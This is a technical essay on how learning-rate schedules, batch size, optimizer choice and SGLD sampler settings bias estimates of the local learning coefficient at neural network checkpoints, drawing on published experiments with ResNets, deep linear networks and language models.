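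If the learning rate instead reaches zero, the weights stop moving, and any remaining displacement from the valley floor stays in the final checkpoint. How far the weights settle depends on the sum of the learning rates during the decay. With a linear decay to zero, the last tenth of the steps contributes only 1% of that sum, so those steps do very little to bring the weights closer to the floor.

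The weights in Liu and colleagues' GPT-2 runs showed signs of not settling fully. The validation loss was lowest at a final learning rate of about 0.00005, and decaying further made it worse, which they attribute to a decay too fast for the weights to keep up. In other runs, they found that the extra loss from decaying too fast was negligible when the decay phase lasted at least 3,000 steps. Dremov and colleagues also found that the shape of the decay affects the final loss, even when every run starts from the same checkpoint and ends at a learning rate of zero.

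In a network whose directions have many different curvatures, the exponential decays in those directions add up to a slower decline. In *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a regression model in which the j-th largest curvature is proportional to j^(−q). The effect of the noise from a single step fades in proportion to the sum of the learning rates since that step, raised to the power −(2 − 1/q), so there is no definite moment at which the weights have settled. For q = 2, a sum ten times as large reduces the leftover noise about 32-fold.

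A checkpoint adjusts faster when the learning rate is raised than when it is lowered. At η = 0.1, the direction with curvature 2 adjusts in about 5 steps instead of 50. If a run returns to its peak rate after a decay, the estimate should therefore fall faster than it rose during the decay. Wen and colleagues trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters on a schedule that returned to the peak learning rate right after each decay. The models did about as well as ones trained with a separate cosine run for each length. Checkpoints from runs of this kind would be well suited to testing the prediction.

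### Momentum, batch size and Adam

Momentum enlarges the spread if the optimizer adds up past gradients. For small learning rates, the variance formula in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) reduces to the plain SGD result with η replaced by η/(1 − μ), where μ is the momentum coefficient. A momentum of 0.9 therefore acts like a tenfold higher learning rate. Some optimizers instead average the gradients, giving each new one a weight of 1 − μ. For these, *Understanding the Role of Momentum in Stochastic Gradient Methods* shows that the leading term of the variance does not depend on momentum. Two runs with the same nominal learning rate and momentum can thus differ tenfold in excess loss because their software defines momentum differently.

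Momentum can also raise checkpoints indirectly. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) argues that on a flat, slowly turning river, momentum helps mainly by allowing a larger learning rate. Checkpoints trained at that larger rate sit higher on the valley walls.

A larger batch averages out more of the noise, so σ² is proportional to 1/B for a batch of B examples. In SGD, the excess loss then depends on η/B, so raising the batch size sixteenfold should have the same effect as cutting the learning rate sixteenfold.

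Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested this on language models with up to 170 million parameters. After 10 billion tokens, they cut the learning rate sixteenfold in one run, raised the batch size sixteenfold in another, and in a third cut the learning rate fourfold and raised the batch size fourfold. The three loss curves were nearly identical. A fourth run, with only a fourfold cut in the learning rate, followed a different curve. Raising the batch size late in training can therefore act as a decay phase at a constant learning rate, and someone who checks only the learning rate would miss it.

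These models were trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, so the agreement is somewhat surprising. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. When noise dominates the gradient, that size is about σ, so the effective learning rate is η/σ and the excess loss is about ησ/4. Liu and colleagues get a similar result, about 0.31ησ, for a simple special case of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. Since σ is proportional to 1/√B, the excess loss should depend on η/√B. By that rule, the run with the sixteenfold larger batch should have matched the run with the fourfold lower learning rate, but it didn't. But Dremov and colleagues found that the best learning rate during decay grew roughly with √B, which fits the η/√B rule better. It is therefore unclear exactly how the effect depends on batch size for Adam, though its direction is clear.

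Adam also changes how excess loss is distributed across directions. In plain SGD, the excess loss in each steep direction is proportional to that direction's σ², but under Adam it is closer to proportional to σ, so the noisiest directions account for a smaller share of the total. Excess loss in shallow directions affects the LLC estimate less, so two checkpoints with the same total excess loss can have different estimates if they come from different optimizers.

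### Lower learning rates allow sharper curvature

The learning rate also limits how steep the valley can be. SGD is stable in a quadratic direction only if the curvature a is below 2/η, so the curvature can't stay above that limit for long. The limit is 20 at η = 0.1 and 200 at η = 0.01. In many networks, the largest curvature grows during training until it reaches this limit and then hovers around it, a state known as the edge of stability.

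*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) reports that in GPT-style models trained with a WSD schedule, the largest curvature fell during warmup, stayed at the limit in the stable phase, and rose again as the learning rate decayed. These models used AdamW, so this is the curvature after Adam's rescaling, which may differ from the curvature that an ordinary SGLD sampler encounters. Belloni and colleagues measured the largest curvature of the loss itself, which also rose during decay in both their language model and their image classifier.

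One experiment did not show this. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) compares two short training runs of SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters. One run kept the learning rate constant, and the other lowered it to zero between steps 1,000 and 2,000. A measure of sharpness stayed similar in both and fell slightly. According to the paper, the runs were probably too short and did not use the model's original training data. The result is therefore weak evidence against the usual pattern.

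Sharper curvature can raise the estimate without changing the true LLC. The shrinking displacement also raises the estimate, so we can't tell from a rise during decay alone which of the two caused it. But the measurements above mostly concern the single steepest direction, whose contribution is already almost at its maximum. At t = 30 and γ = 1, raising the curvature from 2 to 20 increases that direction's contribution only from 0.49 to 0.50. A large effect would require many directions of moderate curvature to sharpen as well, and we can infer little about those from the largest curvature.

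Directions close to the stability limit also have more excess loss than ησ²/4. At ηa = 1.8, the exact formula gives ten times as much, and a tenfold cut in η then reduces the excess loss about 90-fold if the curvature stays the same. The quadratic model is least reliable near the limit, where non-quadratic terms in the loss keep real networks stable, but it suggests that the start of the decay phase could move the estimate more than the proportional rule implies.

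### When the network fits every training example

All of this displacement comes from gradient noise, which exists because different training examples have different gradients. If the network fits every example so well that each example's gradient is zero, then every minibatch gradient is also zero, and so is σ². The weights can then settle on the floor at any stable learning rate.

The noise usually fades before that point. Suppose its variance is proportional to the squared displacement, σ² = sx² for some constant s. The equation for the variance becomes

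v_new = [(1 − ηa)² + η²s] v

If the factor in brackets is below 1, the displacement shrinks towards zero even at a constant learning rate. The LLC estimate would then rise as the network fits its data, although the landscape stays the same.

This case is realistic for small image classifiers, which see the same images many times and often end with a training loss near zero. As Belloni and colleagues note, language models rarely see the same text twice and finish far from zero loss. The next word is also often ambiguous, so gradient noise remains even in a very good model. So finding that the learning rate has little effect on LLC estimates for a fully fitted classifier doesn't show that the effect is small for a language model.

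### Predictions for each phase

A checkpoint's position relative to the valley floor is hardest to predict during warmup. The weights are at first far from any valley floor, and the error left from their random starting point matters much more than the spread from gradient noise. The loss surface also changes quickly. In the language models of Zhou and colleagues, the largest curvature was very high after the first step and then fell steeply. When they cut the warmup to 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled. A learning rate that is too high for the local curvature can move the weights from one region to a flatter one. If that happens, a change in the LLC estimate may reflect a real change in the solution.

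The length of the warmup can affect the loss long after the warmup ends. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, compared runs that reached the same peak learning rate at different speeds. In one pair, the run with the longer warmup had the higher loss at first but the lower loss later, when both runs had long been at the same rate. They attribute this to directions near the stability limit, where each step at the peak rate removes very little of the remaining error. A longer warmup spends more steps at lower rates, which remove that error faster. Two checkpoints saved at the same learning rate can therefore have different displacements from the valley floor.

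The table gives the predicted direction of each effect for a run with persistent gradient noise. The last column applies when the degeneracy of the solution does not change.

| Phase | Displacement in the steep directions | Largest curvature | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warmup | Dominated by error from the random starting point | High at first, then falls | No reliable prediction |
| Late warmup, once the weights are near a floor | Grows with the learning rate | Falls as the stability limit drops | Falls |
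| Stable phase | Steady, with excess loss of about ησ²/4 per steep direction | Stays near the stability limit | Steady, but lower than on the floor |
| Decay phase, or the falling part of a cosine schedule | Shrinks, with shallow directions lagging behind | Usually rises | Rises |
| Constant low rate after decay | Keeps shrinking in the shallow directions | May keep rising towards the new limit | Rises slowly, then levels off |
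| Return to a high rate | Grows within a few steps in the steepest directions | Falls | Falls quickly |
| Larger batch at the same learning rate | Shrinks | May rise, since Zhou and colleagues found narrower valleys with larger batches | Rises |

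## How the sampler's settings change the reading

The same checkpoint can give very different LLC estimates depending on how the researcher sets up the sampler. The localization strength γ and the sampling scale t define the distribution the sampler should draw from. The step size, chain length, burn-in and minibatch size determine how accurately it does so. A poor choice of any of these settings can hide a real difference between two checkpoints or create a false one.

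### Localization strength

When the chain starts at a minimum of the loss, a stronger pull back toward that point (a larger γ) lowers the estimate. A quadratic direction contributes at most half of its correct value when its curvature is γ/t or lower. For chains that diverge or drift away, Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10, though they used 100 for their own small language model.

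At a displaced checkpoint, a stronger pull also reduces the effect of excess loss, but mainly in shallow directions.

In experiments on the language model Pythia-6.9B, Chen and Murfet used a γ of 300 and a t of 10. At these settings the pull outweighs the loss in every direction with a curvature below 30. They discuss the settings in connection with their theorem about why estimates away from a minimum can be reliable, which requires γ to be larger than t times an upper bound on the curvature. In a quadratic model, this condition means that every direction contributes less than half of its proper value, so the theorem covers only settings at which the estimator has lost much of its sensitivity. Real networks may not meet the condition. Chen and Murfet cite a largest curvature of 150 for a small ResNet, five times what their settings allow, and they found no measurements for large transformers.

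### Inverse temperature

Raising the inverse temperature raises t, which makes the estimate depend less on curvature but magnifies the effect of any excess loss. For example, with γ = 1 and a direction of curvature 0.033, raising t from 30 to 300 increases the estimate at the minimum from 0.25 to 0.45. At a checkpoint with an excess loss of 0.001, the same change lowers the estimate from 0.23 to 0.16.

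Chen and Murfet expect the temperature to matter for a different reason. They break the distribution of text down into modes, which are patterns such as one token often following another, ranked by strength. They prove that if the model's gradients and predictions are insensitive to the weak modes, the estimator can barely distinguish the true distribution from a simplified one without those modes. The error bound grows with the inverse temperature t, so at a higher t the simplified distribution has to keep more modes to match the true one equally well. They conclude that the inverse temperature works like a resolution setting, and that rarer word pairs count towards the estimate as it rises.

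This conclusion comes from an upper bound on the error, and Chen and Murfet did not test it by varying the temperature. They say that researchers who estimate LLCs for transformers have hardly studied the temperature's effect, except when choosing settings. If the conclusion is right, a higher t should raise the estimate as finer patterns start to count. Excess loss lowers the estimate, so the two effects could partly cancel.

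### Step size, chain length and burn-in

Lau and colleagues regard the step size as the setting that matters most for accuracy. Its effect on a quadratic direction follows from the same kind of calculation as the spread of SGD. Let κ = ta + γ be the combined strength of the loss and the pull. Each SGLD step multiplies the distance from the settled average by 1 − εκ/2 and adds noise of variance ε. Once the variance has stopped changing, it is

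variance = 1 / (κ(1 − εκ/4))

The correct variance is 1/κ, so a finite step spreads the samples too widely. At a minimum of the loss, this raises the estimate from ρ/2 to (ρ/2)/(1 − εκ/4), and if εκ exceeds 4 the chain diverges. Chen and Murfet point out that physicists have long known that Langevin sampling with a finite step draws from a modified distribution. The sampler's average position does not depend on the step size, so displacement from the minimum lowers the estimate by the same amount at any step size.

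A chain also needs time to settle. When the pull is weak, the expected loss after T steps gives

λ̂ ≈ (1/2 − te)(1 − exp(−εtaT))

The second factor grows from 0 to 1 as the chain gets longer, so stopping early shrinks a direction's contribution towards zero but does not change its sign. Discarding the burn-in matters for the same reason, since the earliest samples are still close to the checkpoint. Keeping them makes the estimate too low at a minimum and can hide part of the descent at a displaced checkpoint.

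The table shows the expected estimate after 200 steps for a direction with a curvature of 2, with t = 30, γ = 1 and no minibatch noise.

| Step size | At the minimum | With an excess loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 0.0003 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.003 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| 0.07 | Diverges | Diverges |

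At the smallest step sizes, both checkpoints look almost perfectly degenerate. At a step size of about 0.025, the displaced checkpoint would give the correct estimate of 0.5, but for the wrong reason.

### Minibatch size

Minibatch gradients add noise of their own to each step. If the gradient noise has variance σ², the total noise in the sampler is larger by a factor of

1 + εt²σ²/4

and the positive part of the estimate grows by the same factor. With σ² = 0.4, t = 30 and a step size of 0.001, the increase is 9%. A minibatch a quarter of the size quadruples σ² and makes it 36%. At t = 4,600 the increase would be 42% even with a step size of 0.0000002.

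The t² in this formula is a practical reason to prefer a small t. To keep the error constant as t grows, the step size must shrink in proportion to 1/t², so the number of steps the sampler needs to settle grows in proportion to t.

To check whether minibatches distort the estimate, Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with a sampler that uses the full dataset at every step and corrects its numerical errors. The two methods agreed throughout on a small network with two hidden layers, using minibatches of 32 and datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. But Lau and colleagues sampled around the weights that had generated the labels and added no noise to those labels. These weights therefore fit every example, and there is hardly any minibatch noise near weights that do.

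At a displaced checkpoint, or at any checkpoint of a language model, gradients vary more between examples, so σ² is larger. The extra noise raises the positive part of the estimate without changing the average descent, so an estimate that would otherwise be negative can come out positive. If σ² falls as the network fits its data, the estimate can also fall during training even if the loss landscape doesn't change.

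### What a failing chain looks like

A researcher can often spot a bad chain from its loss trace, a plot of the loss at each step. In a healthy chain that starts at a minimum, the trace is level after burn-in.

When a chain diverges, the trace shows large spikes or climbs without limit, and the loss may end as NaN ("not a number"). A smaller step usually prevents this but is not guaranteed to. The standard proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate this assumption, because their loss is a polynomial of degree four or higher. If a chain moves far enough from the minimum, the gradient can be too steep for its step size. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider it an open problem to explain why chains in practice usually stay in the region where sampling works.

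If a chain has not settled by the end of the run, its trace is still rising. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate of the coefficient. This failure is easy to miss because the trace is smooth and repeated chains agree.

When a chain escapes, its loss drops below the reference loss and stays there. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* shows such a trace for a network that compresses six features into two dimensions and reconstructs them. The negative estimates in that study arose along training runs, where the researchers used one set of sampler settings throughout because they could not know in advance which critical points a run would visit.

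Preventing most of the escapes required much smaller steps at the points with higher loss. The step size was 0.00005 for the three critical points with the lowest loss and 0.0000005 for the three with the highest. The exact LLCs at the three lowest-loss points are 7, 8.5 and 8.5, and the estimates were 7.7, 9.9 and 9.0. These errors are about as large as the variation between chains.

However, every chain had 10,000 steps, so the chains with the smallest steps had 100 times less opportunity to explore. Smaller steps make escapes rarer partly because the sampler has less time to escape, and it also has less time to settle in the shallow directions. The paper acknowledges that smaller steps need longer chains.

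The loss trace of a displaced checkpoint can resemble that of an escape. If most of the excess loss is in steep directions, the loss falls below the reference from the first few steps. If most of the excess is in shallow directions, the loss may rise at first, as the noise spreads through the steep directions, and then drift down slowly. In an escape from a true minimum, the loss usually stays level for a while and then drops suddenly.

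### What a strong pull or a short chain hides

A strong pull toward the checkpoint and a short chain both suppress the contribution of shallow directions. If those directions contain most of the checkpoint's excess loss, for instance because the valley floor still slopes, suppressing them makes the estimate smoother and more likely to be positive. However, the estimator can then no longer distinguish a truly flat direction from a shallow one.

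The table shows how large this effect would be at published settings. The last two columns give the curvature at which a quadratic direction loses half its contribution, first from the pull alone and then from the limited chain length alone. I assume the default inverse temperature for the superposition model.

| Network | t | γ | Step size | Steps | Cutoff from the pull | Cutoff from the chain length |
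|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (Lau and colleagues) | 4,600 | 1 | 0.0000002 | 3,000 | 0.0002 | 0.25 |
| Superposition model, highest loss | 587 | 0.1 | 0.0000005 | 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.24 |
| Superposition model, lowest loss | 587 | 0.1 | 0.00005 | 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| Pythia-6.9B, larger step (Chen and Murfet) | 10 | 300 | 0.0001 | 100 | 30 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B, smaller step (Chen and Murfet) | 10 | 300 | 0.00001 | 100 | 30 | 69 |

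In the ResNet18 experiments, the chain length limits the estimate far more than γ does, so a large t does less to make the estimate insensitive to curvature. In the earlier example, where the curvature of 1,000 directions triples from 0.033 to 0.1, the estimate from a fully settled chain at t = 4,600 would barely change. With the step size and chain length used for ResNet18, the estimate would rise from about 44 to 121.

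A checkpoint's estimate can therefore rise because some directions have become steep enough to affect the sampler, even though none of them was flat before. Curvature often rises as the learning rate decays, so this effect could be mistaken for an increase in the LLC itself during that phase.

But if the excess loss is in steep directions, neither a moderately shorter chain nor a stronger pull removes much of it.

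### Calibrating the sampler

The usual way to choose a step size is to run the sampler at several step sizes and look for a plateau, a range over which the estimate hardly changes. In the step-size table above, the plateau runs from about 0.0003 to 0.003. The chain has not settled at smaller step sizes, and the numerical error grows at larger ones.

The estimate at the displaced checkpoint also plateaus over the same range of step sizes, but at 0.2 instead of 0.5. So a plateau is evidence that the sampler is accurate, but it can't be used to tell whether the checkpoint is a minimum. Sweeps over t and γ are more useful for detecting displacement.

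A network whose curvatures vary widely may have no plateau. Increasing the step size lets more of the shallow directions settle, so the estimate keeps rising until the steepest direction becomes unstable. When the pull is weak, the largest curvature at which a chain stays stable is about 6T times the curvature of a direction that has half settled after T steps, whatever the step size. A chain of 200 steps can therefore cover curvatures that differ by a factor of roughly 1,000. If the relevant curvatures span a wider range, the chain has to be longer.

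Lau and colleagues recommend another check, borrowed from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA proposes steps much as SGLD does, but rejects some at random to correct for numerical error. The probability of accepting a step depends on how likely the old and new positions are and on how likely the sampler is to propose the step in each direction. SGLD accepts every step, but one can still calculate this probability, for example at every twentieth step, and use the average as a diagnostic.

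Lau and colleagues suggest aiming for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower value means that the numerical error is too large and the step should be smaller. A higher value means that a larger step would save computation. (Their appendix prints this advice the wrong way round, although the reasons it gives support the version here. Its formula also assumes noise of variance 2ε, so for SGLD one should enter half of the sampler's step size.)

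A good acceptance rate does not rule out the other failures. A chain with tiny steps has an acceptance rate close to 1 and may never settle. A chain whose loss falls steadily from a displaced checkpoint can also have a high rate, because it is sampling its distribution accurately. One needs the loss trace to notice either problem.

### One calibration for a whole training run

Lau and colleagues calibrated the sampler once for each set of ResNet18 training runs and used those settings at every checkpoint. This makes the estimates easier to compare, but the settings may suit some checkpoints better than others. When they used one step size for all deep linear networks of similar size, acceptance rates varied widely, and some were low, which may indicate poor estimates.

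Sampler settings calibrated on the final checkpoint may not suit the rest of the run, even though that checkpoint is usually the closest to a minimum. Curvature can be much higher in early warmup, so a step size that works at the end may make the sampler diverge there. A large t may give sensible estimates at the end, when the excess loss is small, but very negative ones during the stable phase.

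If the network's curvature rises during the decay phase, the sampler settles faster at the final checkpoint than at earlier ones, so a chain that is just long enough for the final checkpoint may be too short for the stable phase. It would then underestimate the LLC at the earlier checkpoints, and the estimates would rise during decay even if neither the LLC nor the excess loss had changed.

Recalibrating t or γ at each checkpoint changes the distribution being sampled, so the estimates are not directly comparable. The step size and chain length can vary more safely, provided that each checkpoint's estimate lies on a plateau. A reasonable compromise is to keep t and γ fixed for the whole run and check the step size and loss traces at several checkpoints, including some from before the learning rate decays.

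### A benchmark with known answers

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on deep linear networks, whose exact LLC they could calculate. They were plain SGLD, two versions of SGLD that rescale the step for each weight (one modeled on the optimizer RMSProp, the other on Adam), and two samplers that use momentum, SGHMC and SGNHT.

Hitchcock and Hoogland constructed two kinds of weights that compute the target function exactly. "Special" weights have the lowest LLC of any solution to the task, and they tested these in four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. "Generic" weights are usually less degenerate, and their exact LLCs are much harder to compute, which limited these tests to networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared estimates with the exact LLC at each point, whereas the earlier test by Lau and colleagues compared them only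 with the lowest possible LLC for the task.

The experiment covered 100 learning problems and varied the step size. Each estimate used the last tenth of a single chain of 50,000 steps. The sampler drew minibatches of 500 from a dataset of a million examples, with γ = 1 and β = 1/log n, which makes t about 72,000.

Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but for plain SGLD on the special weights, the step sizes that gave the best average also made many chains diverge. The RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less at a given level of average error. They were also better at ranking pairs of networks by LLC, which matters more than absolute accuracy for comparing checkpoints. Their advantage was clearest at 1 million and 10 million parameters, smaller at 100 million, and less certain at 100,000.

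Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version because its failures are easy to see. When the step size is too large, its loss trace spikes and its estimates can exceed the theoretical maximum, half the parameter count, by orders of magnitude. The Adam version gets worse gradually, and its traces do not clearly show the problem.

RMSProp probably works over a wider range of learning rates because it evens out differences in steepness. Like Adam, it sets each weight's step size from a running average of the squared gradients. It takes smaller steps for weights with large gradients, which keeps them stable, and larger steps for weights with small gradients, which helps them settle. The same factor scales the gradient, the pull toward the trained weights and the variance of the added noise, so as long as the factors stay roughly constant, the rescaling changes how quickly each weight settles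 but not the distribution being sampled.

At generic weights, both the RMSProp and the Adam versions consistently overestimated the LLC, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation. Plain SGLD was accurate there but underestimated the LLC at special weights. The two momentum samplers did best overall in these small networks. A sampler's bias can thus depend on how degenerate the solution is, which could distort a comparison between two stages of training even if both checkpoints were exact minima.

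The benchmark included no displaced points, because all of the constructed weights were exact minima of the population loss, so it can't show which sampler is best for checkpoints from the stable phase. RMSProp's advantage might even make the effect of displacement more visible. If it helps shallow directions settle, the sampler also descends further along them, and the estimate could be lower than with plain SGLD.

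Hitchcock and Hoogland tried both samplers on checkpoints from the training of a small transformer with four attention layers. They estimated the LLC of a single attention head, varying only that head's weights. Across step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003, the RMSProp version gave more consistent LLC curves over training and fewer spikes in the loss trace than plain SGLD. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version failed with NaN values, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates. The exact LLCs of this model are unknown, so the experiment shows that the RMSProp curves depend less on the step size, but not that they are more accurate.

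## Estimates for networks trained with different learning rates and optimizers

The best evidence that the estimator works at slightly displaced checkpoints comes from deep linear networks, whose exact LLCs are known. For image classifiers and transformers, researchers can only compare estimates between networks trained in different ways. Those estimates tend to fall as SGD's learning rate rises and differ widely between optimizers.

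### Deep linear networks trained with SGD

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested the estimator only at the weights that generated the data, which are exact minima. Lau and colleagues also got accurate estimates at weights found by SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9. They drew network shapes at random in six size classes, from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, with up to 40 hidden layers in the largest class. They trained each network to reproduce the outputs of a random linear network. The results cover 93 to 100 networks in each of the five smaller classes and 54 in the largest. Some networks are missing because their sampling chains diverged.

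Lau and colleagues don't report final training losses, but the accuracy of their estimates puts an upper limit on the excess loss. For the larger networks, t was about 72,000, so an excess loss of 0.001 would have lowered a settled chain's estimate by about 72. An estimate within 10% of a true coefficient of 1,000 would require an excess loss below about 0.0014.

It makes sense that the networks came this close, because the training labels contained no noise. A network could fit every example, and gradient noise fades as the fit improves. The experiment shows that SGD can get close enough to a minimum for accurate estimates when an exact fit is possible. It doesn't test the displacement from a minimum that persists when a language model trains at a high learning rate.

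### The ResNet18 experiments

Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They varied one training setting at a time and kept the learning rate constant throughout each run.

| Setting varied | Values | Other settings | Training steps | Steps between estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | Batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 | 1,000 |
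| Batch size | 16 to 1,024, doubling each time | Learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 | 2,500 |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1 | Learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| L2 penalty | Six values from 0 to 0.1 | Learning rate 0.001, batch size 512, no momentum | 50,000 | 1,000 |

Each run was repeated with five random seeds. All checkpoints within a set used the same sampler settings, with t at about 4,600 and minibatches of 2,048 images in the first three sets.

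Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all gave lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. The results for learning rate and batch size were very similar when they repeated those experiments with a momentum of 0.9. A stronger L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, also lowered the estimate. They conclude that all of these changes push training towards simpler networks.

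The L2 result is the hardest to interpret because training minimized the loss plus the penalty, but the sampler used the loss alone. The loss still slopes at the minimum of this sum, because its gradient has to cancel the penalty's. The sampler can move down that slope, which lowers the estimate. A stronger penalty usually makes the slope steeper, so the estimate could fall even if the degeneracy stayed the same.

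### Simpler networks or higher checkpoints?

Displacement predicts the same pattern as simplicity in the other three sets. Every change that lowered the estimate should also have increased the excess loss, at least while gradient noise remained, so we can't tell from the direction of the effect which explanation is right.

The training loss is more informative. Cross-entropy, the loss used here, can't be negative, so a checkpoint's excess loss is at most its training loss. With t at 4,600, displacement can lower the estimate by up to 460 at a training loss of 0.1, but by only 4.6 at a training loss of 0.001. If displacement explained the whole effect, the gap between learning rates should nearly disappear as the training loss approaches zero.

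Lau and colleagues report that the training loss reached zero in most runs and the estimates still differed, so displacement probably doesn't explain most of the gap late in training. It could matter a great deal at early checkpoints, where the loss and the gradient noise are still high. Removing negative estimates by hand, as Lau and colleagues did, probably didn't create the gap either. If displacement caused the negative estimates, they would have been most common at high learning rates, and removing them would have raised the averages there and narrowed the gap.

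Readers can make this comparison between early and late checkpoints only by eye, because Lau and colleagues plot the losses and estimates without listing their values. A loss of 0.01 could still lower the estimate by 46, but it looks like zero on most plots. They also don't say which runs failed to reach zero loss. No run changed its learning rate partway through, so the data can't show whether the estimate for a network trained at a learning rate of 0.2 would have risen after the rate was lowered.

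The higher test accuracy is evidence that the networks differed, since moving around at a higher loss in the same valley would not normally improve a network's predictions. Networks that fit their training data equally well can also differ in their true LLC. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) derives exact LLC values for a small network that learns addition modulo a prime p. In the typical case, a solution with K distinct hidden units has an LLC of K(3p − 1)/2 if K is not too large, so a solution with half as many distinct units has half the LLC.

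However, a third explanation also fits the learning-rate results, which is that the runs made different amounts of progress in the same number of steps. One measure of progress along the valley floor is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. This sum was 150 at the end of the run at 0.005. The run at 0.2 had already reached 200 after 1,000 steps, so its first estimate during training came after more progress than the run at 0.005 ever made. Runs at neighbouring learning rates can be compared more fairly, at points where their sums are equal. For example, the run at 0.1 had the same sum after 15,000 steps as the run at 0.05 had after 30,000.

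How far training has progressed matters because the cross-entropy loss has no minimum at finite weights once the classifier gets every training example right. Greater confidence always lowers the loss further. With two classes, the loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the correct class's score minus the other's. When m is large, both the loss and its second derivative with respect to m are approximately e^(−m), which is about 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10.

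The curvature tends to fall along with the loss as the network becomes more confident. With the sampler settings for ResNet18, the chains are so short that a direction with a curvature of 0.25 loses half its contribution to the estimate. Networks trained at a high learning rate could therefore have lower estimates because they had become more confident, even if they had no more flat directions than the others. The stability limit could add to this effect, since it allows curvatures up to 400 at a learning rate of 0.005 but only up to 10 at 0.2.

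The batch-size runs avoid part of this problem, because they all had the same learning rate and the same number of steps. But the number of passes through the training set grew with batch size, from 32 with batches of 16 to 2,048 with batches of 1,024. The small-batch runs had less opportunity to fit every example, so displacement is a more plausible explanation for their low estimates. The experiments make it likely that the networks really differ, but they don't show how much of the gap in the estimates comes from degeneracy.

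### Entropy-SGD and natural gradient descent

Changing the optimizer can also change the estimate. Lau and colleagues compared SGD with entropy-SGD, which is designed to find weights with a low local free energy. They trained a network with 1.9 million parameters on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, until it misclassified fewer than one training image in 10,000. As they expected, entropy-SGD gave lower LLC estimates over 80 training repetitions, although both optimizers' estimates were on the order of 1,000.

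Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), in *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, tested natural gradient descent (NGD), which they expected to have the opposite effect. NGD multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which approximates the curvature near a good solution. This makes its steps larger in flat directions, and they expected those steps to carry the weights out of degenerate regions. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and NGD gave higher LLC estimates than SGD over a range of network sizes. Smoothing the Fisher matrix more heavily, which makes NGD behave more like SGD, lowered the estimates.

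Displacement probably can't explain this result. If NGD divides each step by the curvature a, the update in a quadratic direction is

x_new = (1 − η)x − ηξ/a

where ξ is the gradient noise, as before. Once the variance of x has stopped changing, the average excess loss is about ησ²/(4a) for small η, compared with ησ²/4 for SGD. At the same learning rate, NGD therefore leaves the weights higher above the floor in every direction with a curvature below 1, and most directions in a network are much flatter than that. This should push NGD's estimates below SGD's, but they were higher.

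Curvature is a better candidate explanation, since the trace of the Hessian (the sum of the curvatures in all directions) was also higher for NGD. But the LLC estimates did not simply track the trace, which kept falling during training after the estimates had levelled off.

Saghir and colleagues also trained a network with SGD until its estimate was stable, then continued training from those weights with each optimizer. The estimate often rose under NGD but stayed level or rose more slowly under SGD. Raising NGD's learning rate made the estimate rise faster and level off at a higher value, the opposite of the pattern in the ResNet18 experiments.

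To check whether larger steps alone could cause the rise, they increased SGD's learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.01 from the same kind of starting point. The LLC estimate did not rise, but the training and validation losses fell sharply. This supports their claim that the type of step matters, not only its size. It also undermines their suggestion that SGD had come close to a highly degenerate minimum before the switch. Since a higher learning rate could still reduce the loss so much, the network had probably not converged, even though its LLC estimate was stable.

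A drop in excess loss should have raised the estimate. The network may have moved to a more degenerate solution at the same time, or the original sampler may have been unable to reach the lower loss from the starting point. Saghir and colleagues do not give the sampler's step size, chain length or γ, so it's hard to judge which explanation is more likely. They acknowledge that the LLC is valid in theory only at minima, but treat the estimates during training as experimentally meaningful.

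### SGD and AdamW with the same order of degeneracy

Networks trained with different optimizers can have the same kind of degenerate direction and still have very different LLC estimates. *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) measures how flat the loss is along individual "dead" directions, which the network has stopped using. If the loss rises as the 2k-th power of the distance along a dead direction, that direction has order k and contributes 1/(2k) to the LLC when it is independent of the others. The method finds k by moving the weights along the direction and measuring how quickly the Fisher information grows, so it does not need a sampler.

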